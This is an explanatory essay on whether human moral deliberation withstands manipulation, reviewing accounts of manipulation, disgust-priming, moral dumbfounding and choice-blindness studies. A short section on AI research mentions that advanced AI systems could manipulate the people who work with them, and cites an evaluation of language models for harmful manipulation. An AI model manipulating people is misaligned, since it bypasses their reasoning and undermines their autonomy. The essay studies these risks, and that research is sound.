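# Is human moral deliberation robust to manipulation?

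## What it means for moral deliberation to be robust

Moral deliberation is the conscious weighing of reasons to reach or revise a moral judgement. People do it alone and with others, in families, juries, ethics committees and online arguments. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much of moral life it governs, and about how easily someone who wants a particular verdict can bypass it. Deliberation is robust if it responds to morally relevant reasons and not to morally irrelevant influences. Both conditions are necessary because judgements change for good reasons as well as bad ones.

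Moral judgments can change for a bad reason, as in an experiment with hypnosis. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized highly suggestible people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read one ordinary word ("take" for some, "often" for others), and to forget the instruction. The participants then rated short stories from 0 (not at all morally wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). In one story, which contained no wrongdoing, a student council representative named Dan picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Participants gave Dan an average rating of 2.7 when the story lacked their trigger word and 14.0 when it included it. The higher rating is still near the innocent end of the scale, but some participants condemned him and looked for grounds, such as "It just seems like he's up to something."

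The example of a good reason comes from The New Yorker's profile *Conversion via Twitter* (2015). Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation that picketed funerals with signs saying God hated gay people. One sign demanded the death penalty for them. David Abitbol, a Jewish blogger who had been debating Phelps-Roper for months, pointed out that her own mother had had a child outside marriage, which Leviticus also treats as a capital crime. The church's standard reply was that her mother had repented. Abitbol answered that gay people could not repent if someone killed them first. Phelps-Roper saw a double standard and raised it with her mother. She did not accept her mother's answer and concluded that the church was wrong.

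Phelps-Roper's liking for Abitbol may also have swayed her, since he had set out to be so nice that church members would find it hard to hate him. The story rests on her own memory of why she changed her mind. Still, the point about repentance is relevant to the sign no matter who makes it or how pleasantly, whereas the word "often" is irrelevant to Dan.

The judgement changed in both cases, so a change in judgement can't by itself show whether deliberation is robust. Counting every change as a weakness would fault Phelps-Roper for noticing an inconsistency, while counting every change as open-mindedness would credit the people who began to suspect Dan.

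### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them true and relevant reasons, while manipulation does so by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, in which a rational persuader succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny, while a manipulator deliberately avoids or weakens that scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead emphasizes influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. A guilt trip that its target recognizes would therefore count as manipulation on the first account but not on the second.

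Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews several accounts and finds awkward cases for all of them.

The oldest account of manipulation, that it bypasses reason, is too narrow if read strictly and too broad if read loosely. The strict reading would cover subliminal advertising if it worked the way people imagine, but it excludes nearly everything that people ordinarily call manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging, which give the target plenty to think about. If any non-rational influence counts, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation too. The candidate wears a good suit to make an impression, and the suit is poor evidence of what they are like from day to day, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

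A narrower version equates manipulation with hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This fits misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) well, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and how they mean to get it.

On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced fear, or guilt out of proportion to the offence. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello. Emotional blackmail is the hard case for this account, because a friend who threatens to sulk and withdraw, and means it, has not lied or induced any error. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk grants that the trickery account covers many standard examples but argues that it "fails where it matters most".

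Some people think of manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. This account easily covers emotional blackmail. Its standard example is a doctor who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, so the patient takes it to avoid upsetting them. The account has trouble covering Iago, who can manipulate Othello by planting suspicions without pressuring him at all. Most of its defenders accept this and claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

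More recent proposals again explain manipulation in terms of reasons. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, though this leaves open whose reasons and what kind. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and treats it as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that the criterion of bypassing reason misses real cases and is harder to measure in practice than hiddenness.

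Experimenters can learn a lot without settling any of this. They need only agree that some feature of a case is morally irrelevant, change it, and see whether people's verdicts change. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls judgements reliable when they are sensitive only to factors people endorse as morally relevant. It acknowledges that calling a factor irrelevant itself depends on moral theory. This matters little for the order of two stories or a smell in the room, because almost every theory agrees that these are irrelevant. Emotion is harder to classify. When people are asked to apply the Golden Rule, they have to imagine being on the receiving end, and what they then feel may be exactly what they ought to take into account.

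### Two rates

Measuring robustness takes two numbers. The slip rate is how often a verdict changes when only an irrelevant feature changes. The uptake rate is how often a verdict changes when someone adds a relevant reason. A robust judge has a low slip rate and a high uptake rate.

In a hypothetical test, three judges each rule on two versions of 200 cases. In 100 cases, the versions differ only in wording or order. In the other 100, the second version adds a fact that should reverse the verdict, such as that the driver who hit the pedestrian had just had a first seizure that nobody could have foreseen.

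| Judge | Slip rate | Uptake rate | Total changes | Share of changes with a relevant reason behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | none to count |
| Gullible | 70 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 145 | 52% |
| Discerning | 5 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 75 | 93% |

The stubborn judge has a perfect slip rate, better than the discerning judge's, and the gullible judge has the best uptake rate. Only the gap between the two rates identifies the discerning judge, whose gap is 65 points, compared with 0 and 5 for the other two. An experiment that varies only irrelevant features can therefore detect slips, but if nobody slips, it can't distinguish good deliberation from obstinacy.

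People sometimes answer differently when they read the same story twice, so an experimenter with real data would have to measure how often this happens before attributing a change in verdict to the wording or to an added reason. An uptake rate of 100% is ideal only when the added reason is decisive. A relevant but weak reason should leave many verdicts unchanged.

The last column assumes that the judge meets equal numbers of good reasons and irrelevant nudges. If nine in ten attempts are irrelevant nudges, the shares fall even though both judges are as good at judging as before. Out of 1,000 attempts, the discerning judge then changes 70 verdicts for a good reason and 45 because of a nudge, so the share changed for a good reason falls from 93% to 61%. The gullible judge's share falls to 11%.

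### Typical attempts and the most effective ones

Both rates are averages over the cases an experimenter chose, so they measure average-case robustness, or resistance to a typical attempt at influence. Worst-case robustness is resistance to the most effective attempt an adversary can find, and it can be poor even when the average is good. For example, the discerning judge's five slips might be scattered at random, or they might all involve flattery, in which case anyone who spots the pattern can use flattery every time.

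A manipulator who needs only one success can get it through persistence, even without a pattern to find. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that an AI system's values need to withstand only the optimization pressure the system will actually apply to them, not every conceivable amount. By the same reasoning, human moral deliberation would count as robust if it could withstand as much effort as real persuaders can put into one target. That standard seems more useful than requiring deliberation to withstand all pressure or none, though what it requires changes whenever persuasion becomes easier.

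Moral judgement and behaviour can also change separately. After Phelps-Roper decided that the church was wrong about the death penalty, she quietly stopped holding its death penalty sign, but she stayed in the church and kept holding the signs she still believed in. The patient who takes the drug to placate the doctor has changed their behaviour but not their opinion of the drug. A study that measures only compliance therefore doesn't show whether anyone's moral judgement changed. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues measure belief and behaviour separately. Their participants rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system, and are then asked in further tasks to make a commitment in principle and a commitment of money.

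### Where moral judgements come from

Dual-process theory holds that judgement draws on fast, automatic, often emotional processes and on slower reflective ones that can override them. The psychologist Joshua Greene links the fast processes to verdicts about rights and duties and the slow ones to weighing the greater good, though several philosophers reject this pairing. Overriding a fast response takes time and attention, so hurry, stress and distraction should make failures more common, and a persuader can bypass reflection by creating urgency. Noticing an influence may not be enough to override it. One of Wheatley and Haidt's participants remembered the hypnotic instruction and reported that the word "still disgusted me anyway and affected my ratings".

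Haidt's social intuitionist model of 2001 gives reflection a smaller part. Intuition produces the judgement, and reasoning usually follows, largely to justify it to other people. Such reasoning is often post-hoc rationalization, which means giving reasons for a judgement that those reasons did not produce. If Haidt is right, telling people to think harder on their own would do little for the slip rate and might only give them better justifications for the same judgements. People can still change each other's minds in this model, because what one person says can trigger a new intuition in another. Phelps-Roper changed her mind while arguing with a man she liked, which is roughly how Haidt would expect it to happen.

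Haidt's rationalist rivals hold that reasoning does more than justify verdicts people have already reached. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field before Haidt, thought that moral reasoning produces judgements and matures in stages. Paul Bloom has argued that intuition alone cannot explain why moral values change over history. Other research asks which facts people use, leaving open how quickly they use them. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, separates these questions and describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman in which Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class, burns her partner in some versions but not in others. Ratings of how wrongly Jenny acted depended on what she believed and wanted, and hardly at all on what happened. Ratings of blame also depended on the outcome. Belief and desire are relevant on most moral theories, so an instant verdict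 based on them would do well on both rates. However, Guglielmo also reports that, on some models, people first disapprove and then see more intention and causation than was there.

### Reading effect sizes

Most experiments in this field report how much average ratings changed, not how many verdicts changed. Researchers put these results on a common scale using an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, d = 0.11 means a shift of about 2 points. A randomly chosen person from the higher group would outscore one from the lower group about 53 times in 100. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

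Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data with a total sample of 72,443 and found that people who feel disgust more easily tend to judge more harshly. The correlation was r = .23, on a scale from −1 to 1. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, which here is about 5%. This correlation doesn't show that making someone feel disgust would change their verdict.

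Wheatley and Haidt report r = .39 for the Dan story, which converts to a d of about 0.85, a large effect by convention. Yet the average rating moved only 11 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who read the story without the trigger word rated Dan close to zero, and a modest shift produces a large effect size when scores are bunched together.

Later evidence also counts against the result. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, combined 50 studies that induced irrelevant disgust and found an effect of d = 0.11. The estimate fell to −0.01 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, from 2024, still says it is unclear whether such effects replicate. Dan's story is a clear example of what a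 slip would look like, but it is weak evidence that passing disgust often causes one.

### Why AI researchers ask

Some AI safety proposals treat human deliberation as a standard that AI systems should match or serve. Raphaël Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), argues that people are harder to manipulate than large language models (the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots) because people can deliberate about conflicting norms. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, wants AI systems to extend ethical concepts to unfamiliar cases in ways that people would endorse. One of his main examples is the concept of manipulation, since advanced systems will be in a position to manipulate the people who work with them. Others would align AI with idealized deliberation, the reasoning people would do with more time, knowledge and freedom from pressure.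 These proposals use human deliberation either as a benchmark to compare AI systems with or as a target to align them to. The difference matters because people might resist manipulation better than any chatbot and still reach conclusions that developers should not build into AI systems.

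## Moral dumbfounding in interview studies

If people base a moral judgement on reasons, they should give it up, or at least hold it less firmly, once all those reasons have failed. Haidt and two colleagues tested this by rebutting people's reasons one by one. People are morally dumbfounded when they keep the judgement while admitting they have no reason for it. Haidt took such cases as support for the social intuitionist model because they suggest that knowing an act is wrong and explaining why are separate processes.

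Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during their college vacation, decide one night in a cabin that it would be fun to have sex. Julie is on the pill and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to repeat it, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked students whether this was OK. When students said no and gave a reason, the interviewer played devil's advocate, pointing out that two forms of contraception ruled out inbreeding and that nobody had been harmed. If a student called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that this did not make it wrong.

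At first 20% of the students approved of what Julie and Mark did, and by the end 32% did. The rest still condemned it, and 23 students said at some point that they could not explain their judgement. Only two said so about the Heinz dilemma, a comparison story in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe some students trying one unsuccessful explanation after another, fidgeting and laughing nervously. Others did not mind the interview at all, and Haidt told Sommers (2005) that Scott Murphy, the honors student who ran the experiment, called them "comfortably dumbfounded".

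The study interviewed thirty students at one university, a small sample for such an influential finding. No journal published it, and it appeared as a 29-page report from the psychology department at Lund University. *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, a doctoral thesis (McHugh, 2018), describes it as the only direct evidence for dumbfounding before the thesis's own experiments.

### Reasons the students gave up

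The interviewer's rebuttals work only if the students believe the story. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but doubted that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20). Every student rated at least one assurance at 40 or lower.

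The researchers then ran a version of the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. Nineteen of the 21 heard the interviewer argue that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them reversed their verdict. But their average number of reasons fell from about 2 to 0.3, and 15 students chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

These students showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded, yet all 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or for people close to them. Many had also dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address. Some had said that the act could have caused harm, which remains true of a risky act that turns out well, just as drunk driving is still wrong when the driver gets home safely. Ten students had appealed to a moral rule, such as the rule against incest, and seven of them later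 said that they had no strong reason.

When the researchers pointed out the conflict to 17 students, all of them agreed that they should not have denied having reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible. Royzman and colleagues compare saying that one has no reason to a false confession, with a psychologist in the role of the detective.

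The interview thus applies social pressure. A student who keeps mentioning harm after the interviewer has ruled it out risks looking slow or uncooperative, and people tend to defer to whoever is running an experiment. In one short interview, a researcher with a script talked most of these students out of their reasons, including good ones, but could not talk any of them out of their verdict. The same method would have worked for someone who wanted them to say they had no case, but not for someone who wanted them to approve of Julie and Mark.

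Royzman and colleagues also looked for students who were dumbfounded in the full sense. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and set aside everyone who had a reason to condemn the act, either because they doubted the story's assurances or because they thought violating a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Fourteen students remained, and only four had condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four reversed her verdict, and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. A third explained that they had said "not OK" to report what society thinks. That left one student in 53, or 1.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

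Ten of the 14 students without a reason approved of the act, compared with 7 of the other 39. We would expect this if the students based their verdicts on reasons, but it could also happen if they formed their reasons after reaching a verdict. The students gave their verdicts four weeks before anyone asked what they believed about harm, and Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people who judge an act wrong may then come to see harm in it. They answer that such a belief is still sincere, so the person does have a reason. That seems right about dumbfounding, but it is less reassuring about deliberation, because a belief in harm that came from the verdict is a post-hoc rationalization.

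### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), reply that endorsing a reason when someone offers it doesn't show that the judgement rested on it. In their example, a man turns down a swim because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway, and the man heartily agrees, although the crowd had nothing to do with his decision.

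To count dumbfounded people without an interviewer, they used a method from an earlier paper, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*. Participants judge the story on a computer, read prepared counterarguments, and then see a question asking how the behaviour can be wrong if it harmed no one. They have three options:

- There is nothing wrong with it.
- It is wrong, but they can't think of a reason.
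- It is wrong, and they can provide a valid reason.

Anyone who condemns the act but can't think of a reason counts as dumbfounded. In the 2017 experiments, 20% of one sample and 16% of another met this definition. The figures rose to 32% and 24% when the researchers also counted bare declarations such as "it's just wrong". Royzman and colleagues object to counting these, because a person who says that incest is just wrong may be stating a rule. The 2020 paper accepts this objection and treats such declarations as reasons.

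The 2020 paper also has a stricter rule for excluding people. Royzman and colleagues excluded anyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on a moral norm. McHugh and colleagues excluded only those who had also written down such a reason before the researchers asked about harm in the story. In their largest experiment, 88 of the 502 people gave the dumbfounded answer. Royzman's rule left 84 people in the analysis, of whom 9 (11%) were dumbfounded. McHugh's rule left 294, of whom 52 (18%) were dumbfounded.

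They compared the two rules on people who had said there was nothing wrong with the act. These people were not condemning the act, so excluding them for having a reason to condemn it was a mistake. Royzman's rule wrongly excluded 66 of 125 people (53%), and the stricter rule wrongly excluded 7 (6%). In two smaller experiments, the rates were about 55% for Royzman's rule and under 10% for the stricter one.

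However, the test detects only false exclusions. People who approve of an act hardly ever write down a reason to condemn it, so a rule that requires a written reason was bound to score well. A rule that excluded nobody would have scored a perfect 0%. Royzman and colleagues worry about the opposite error, counting people as dumbfounded when they have a reason but never wrote it down. The false-exclusion rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

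McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people who appeal to harm condemn boxing and contact sports. Almost nobody was consistent. The test seems too demanding, since someone can accept a risk of injury in rugby without accepting a risk to a family for one night's fun.

The two teams drew different conclusions from similar numbers. Under Royzman's rule, the 9 dumbfounded people in the large experiment make up 1.8% of all 502 participants, almost the same as Royzman's 1.9%. Much of the dispute is about whom to include in the denominator and what counts as having a reason. McHugh and colleagues also point out that Royzman's four candidates fell to one only after interviewers confronted them with their inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers. The initial four in 53 was significantly more than zero, so social pressure can apparently remove dumbfounding as well as produce it.

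### Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern samples

All of this work used Western participants. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the three-option question to samples from China, India, and several countries, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. The Chinese and Indian participants read the Julie and Mark story, the Heinz dilemma, a story about a lab assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a cadaver, and one about someone who pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. For the third sample, the researchers replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with less offensive ones about a broken promise to a dying mother and a family that eats its dead dog.

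| Share giving the dumbfounded answer | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Cannibalism | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Trolley | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Heinz | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Broken promise | not used | not used | 9% |
| Eating the dog | not used | not used | 16% |
| At least one story | 50% | 49% | 39% |

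Another 123 Chinese students read only the cannibalism story, and 38% were dumbfounded. The samples came largely through universities and are not representative of their countries, but they show that dumbfounding is not limited to Western students.

The figures in the last row look high partly because each person had several chances to be dumbfounded. If the Indian participants' answers to the four stories were independent, 59% would have been dumbfounded at least once. The actual figure was 49%, which is compatible with most people having reasons most of the time.

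About a quarter of the Indian sample said it was wrong to push a person off a bridge in the trolley story, but that they couldn't think of a reason. This is odd, because the obvious reason is that the fall or the trolley will kill the person. Perhaps they had thought of the death but, after reading the counterarguments, no longer considered it a good enough reason. McHugh and colleagues argue against the possibility that people choose this answer because they lack confidence in reasons they do have. They note that people who choose it explicitly admit to having no reason, and that people seem to dislike giving this answer. But the trolley result makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

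People may also have reasons they can't put into words. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) suggest that many people condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, whatever the outcome. When they made the pair first cousins, which spread the ratings out more, they found that people who thought harm was more likely also judged the act more wrong (r = .64).

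This kind of correlation is open to McHugh's objection, so they also ran an experiment with 636 people. Some participants read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. Others read three irrelevant ways the story could have gone differently, such as the cousins travelling in Switzerland. Reading about the possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.23). The effect on the cannibalism story was similar (d = 0.29).

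This is some evidence of uptake. The change was small, though, and was towards harsher judgement of acts that many already condemned. It doesn't show that people would have softened if convinced there was no risk. Disgust was also more strongly correlated with the verdict on the cousins than perceived risk was (r = .80 against .61), so Stanley and colleagues have not ruled out Haidt's explanation. They don't claim to have, and they accept that feelings drive some people's judgements.

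### Failure or defence

At least some people seem to hold on to a moral verdict after running out of reasons they can state. Whether this is a weakness depends on what purpose their stubbornness serves.

Moral dumbfounding may be a failure to respond to argument. The student concedes every point but keeps the same verdict, as the stubborn judge with an uptake rate of zero would. *Just wrong?* opens with a possible real-life case from 2016, when a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, without addressing its arguments about discrimination and personal autonomy. If poor reflection causes dumbfounding, distracting people should increase it and helping them reflect should reduce it. McHugh tried both kinds of manipulation in seven experiments and found only weak evidence that they made a difference.

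Keeping a moral conviction after running out of reasons for it may instead be a defence against clever argument. Losing an argument on the spot is weak evidence of being wrong, especially when the opponent chose the topic and prepared the rebuttals. The students were hearing about Julie and Mark for the first time, whereas the interviewer had a script. Anyone who gave up a moral conviction whenever they were stuck for an answer would be easy for a skilled arguer to manipulate. People who know they can be outargued are sensible to keep their convictions at least until they have had time to think and ask others.

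Astuti and Bloch, anthropologists with long fieldwork experience in Madagascar, come close to this reading, although they don't discuss manipulation. People there told them that incest makes crops fail and canoes overturn, but could not satisfactorily explain why. Astuti and Bloch think the question about two individuals raises a larger one about what a society that allowed incest would be like. In their view, the American students became frustrated because they had to pretend that shared moral rules depend on each person having a good argument for them. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, a reply to their paper, questions whether a threat to the social order is needed to explain why people can't account for a judgement.

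*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, a theory by McHugh and colleagues, offers a simpler explanation. People learn without much discussion that taboo acts are wrong. When the subject comes up, they express disgust and talk about something else, so they get little practice at giving reasons. If this is correct, stubbornness protects whatever people learned, good or bad. That stubbornness would have kept Megan Phelps-Roper holding the death penalty sign even after she ran out of good answers to Abitbol.

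Both readings predict that people will hold firm in Haidt's interview, so repeating it can't decide between them. An experiment that varied the quality of the argument could. Researchers could give each participant an argument that people admit they can't answer, either a sound one or one with a hidden flaw, and ask for a verdict immediately and again a week later. If stubbornness is a defence, sound arguments should persuade people more often than flawed ones, at least after a week. If, say, 40% changed their minds after a sound argument and 10% after a flawed one, that would favour the defence reading. If 10% changed their minds in both groups, stubbornness would look like a failure to respond to argument. Researchers could also vary who makes the argument, since a useful defence should be stronger against someone who stands to gain.

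Incest would be a poor topic for this experiment, because people disagree about which arguments about it are sound. A case that depends on a checkable fact or a step of logic would be better. None of the dumbfounding experiments described above varied the quality of the argument in this way. The closest is the follow-up to Royzman's survey, in which three students sincerely condemned the act without having a reason. Two of them revised either their verdict or their principle when they saw that the two conflicted. This is weak evidence against plain stubbornness, because there were only three students and an interviewer was pressing them to be consistent.

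Even if refusing to be convinced is a real defence, it would work only against arguments. Much manipulation, such as a guilt trip or a friend's flattery, doesn't rely on argument. People whose verdicts rest mainly on feeling might even be easier to influence through their feelings, although the disgust experiments give this idea little support. Haidt's interviewer only argued with the students, so the interviews can't show how they would have responded to an influence they did not notice, such as the secret swapping of answers in choice blindness experiments.

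## Experiments that secretly change answers, order or wording

An experimenter can test whether people's reasons produce their moral verdicts by changing something they don't notice, or would call irrelevant if they did. If the verdicts change too, the reasons people give can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 70% of people approve of an act when they read about it before a similar case, and 50% when they read about it afterwards. Hardly anyone will mention the order when asked why, but it determined the verdict for at least a fifth of them. The experiment doesn't show which people those were, and the rest may have judged on exactly the reasons they gave.

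Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because they work on one person at a time. The experimenter secretly replaces someone's answer with its opposite, then asks them to explain the new answer. Any reasons they give for it can't have produced their original answer.

### Reversed answers on a clipboard

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a stage magic trick to do this with moral opinions. They recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave them a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. The volunteers rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime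 and terrorism.

Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a volunteer folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had given a 9 to a statement forbidding surveillance now had a 9 beside one permitting it.

The experimenter then asked the volunteer to turn back, read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up each answer in a question, for example by asking whether the volunteer did agree that surveillance should be permitted.

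The volunteers caught about 47% of the reversals, including a few they mentioned only when the experimenter asked at the end whether anything had seemed odd. Overall, 69% of the volunteers missed at least one. That widely quoted figure is higher than the miss rate for a single reversal, just over half, because most people had two chances to miss one. Hardly anyone suspected a trick, and those who objected assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

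Many of the others defended the reversed answer. Three raters read the transcribed explanations without knowing the original ratings and judged which side each speaker was on. All three agreed that 53% of the volunteers had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The strength of the arguments also matched the reversed ratings, so people whose answer had been switched from one extreme to the other argued forcefully for the view they had just rejected.

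Indifference only partly explains this. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to catch its reversal, but the volunteers still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

The volunteers had good reason to trust marks they had made minutes earlier, and they would not expect the questions on the clipboard to change. That does not explain why the reversed statement did not seem wrong to them as they read it aloud. Hall and colleagues think the result supports theories like Haidt's, in which people construct their reasons after reaching a verdict. But they also think it poses a difficulty for those theories, because a gut feeling against surveillance should have made endorsing it uncomfortable. They suggest that argument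 plays a larger part in moral judgement than such theories allow, since the volunteers had used their powers of argument on themselves.

### Attitudes a week later

Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick at once, so their experiment can't show whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing the trick. In their first experiment, 140 people marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. Software had moved two of these, chosen at random, to the other side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones.

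When participants accepted an altered answer, 73% of their ratings were on the new side of the scale a few minutes later, and 41% still were after a week. Among unaltered answers, 12% of ratings had switched sides after a week. However, these percentages leave out everyone who caught the change, and those people may differ from people who accept a false answer. A fairer comparison, between all the altered answers, caught or not, and all the unaltered ones, shows that an alteration moved attitudes by an average of about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and by a modest 4 to 5 points after a week.

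Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to give reasons. Among altered answers that participants accepted, giving reasons added almost 10 points to the shift measured a few minutes later. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people persuade themselves of the new view, and they replicated the finding with another 232 people. In the first experiment, though, those who gave reasons caught slightly more of the alterations (53% against 44%, a gap that could be chance), and across all altered answers giving reasons made no clear difference. Being asked to explain an answer might help some people notice that it isn't theirs, and strengthen the new view in those who don't notice.

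The same method seems to work on religion. McKay, Hall and colleagues (*I once was blind*, 2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death or whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants accepted and justified the reversed answers, and the religious attitudes they expressed afterwards shifted towards those answers by more than one standard deviation. Religious participants noticed the changes about as often as atheists did.

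Voting proved harder to change in Argentina. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues sent three magicians posing as political researchers into the streets of Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential runoff. The magicians reversed some of the answers 56 people gave about policy, and the participants noticed 40% of the reversals. The magicians then added up the doctored answers and told each person that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Nobody changed their vote, and some people said the questions hadn't touched on what they really cared about.

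In an online version, 5% of the people whose answers were reversed changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were left alone, and that difference could also be chance. An earlier Swedish experiment had shifted voting intentions. Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in reversed answers even when they didn't correct them, and call this unconscious detection. The website moved every reversed answer to just past the middle of the scale, so a simpler explanation may be that people report less confidence in mild opinions.

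Rationalization helped the Buenos Aires voters resist manipulation. Their excuses for ignoring the score sound improvised, but the score was fake, so they were right to ignore it. They lost track of several of their opinions but kept the commitment those opinions supposedly supported.

### Noticing and keeping quiet

All these experiments rest on the assumption that people who say nothing have noticed nothing. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested that assumption with aesthetic choices in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In one experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and in another, 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces. A computer then showed them their choice and asked them to explain it, but on eight occasions it showed the picture they had rejected.

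The people judging photographs mentioned 56% of these swaps. Afterwards the researchers gave them a sheet with all the pairs and asked them to mark the swapped ones. They marked 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and only about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key.

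Pupils widen when people are surprised, so the researchers also measured pupil size before anyone spoke. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person went on to mention the swap. There is less evidence on swaps that people neither mentioned nor marked later, because the photograph experiment produced only 16 usable recordings of these. Pupils did widen on such trials with faces. Perhaps people noticed the swap and then forgot it, but pupils might also respond to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of.

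Faces were also harder to remember. People later identified only 29% of the face swaps they had not mentioned, so they may really have missed many of them. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report.

Whether people stay silent about a swap also depends on how competent the experimenter seems. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), 77 students chose between faces on a computer that swapped three of their choices. Between the first and second swaps, most of the students saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor playing a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he wasn't really up to it. A control group saw no error.

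| Share reporting the swap | Competent researcher | No error | Incompetent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Next swap after it | 11% | 13% | 44% |
| Last swap | 15% | 29% | 30% |

The 44% figure represents about 12 of 27 people, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant by the last swap. Still, the jump to 44% is hard to explain if people have no access to their own choices. Students who trusted the laboratory had reason to doubt their memory or keep quiet, while those who had watched a researcher fumble could blame the equipment.

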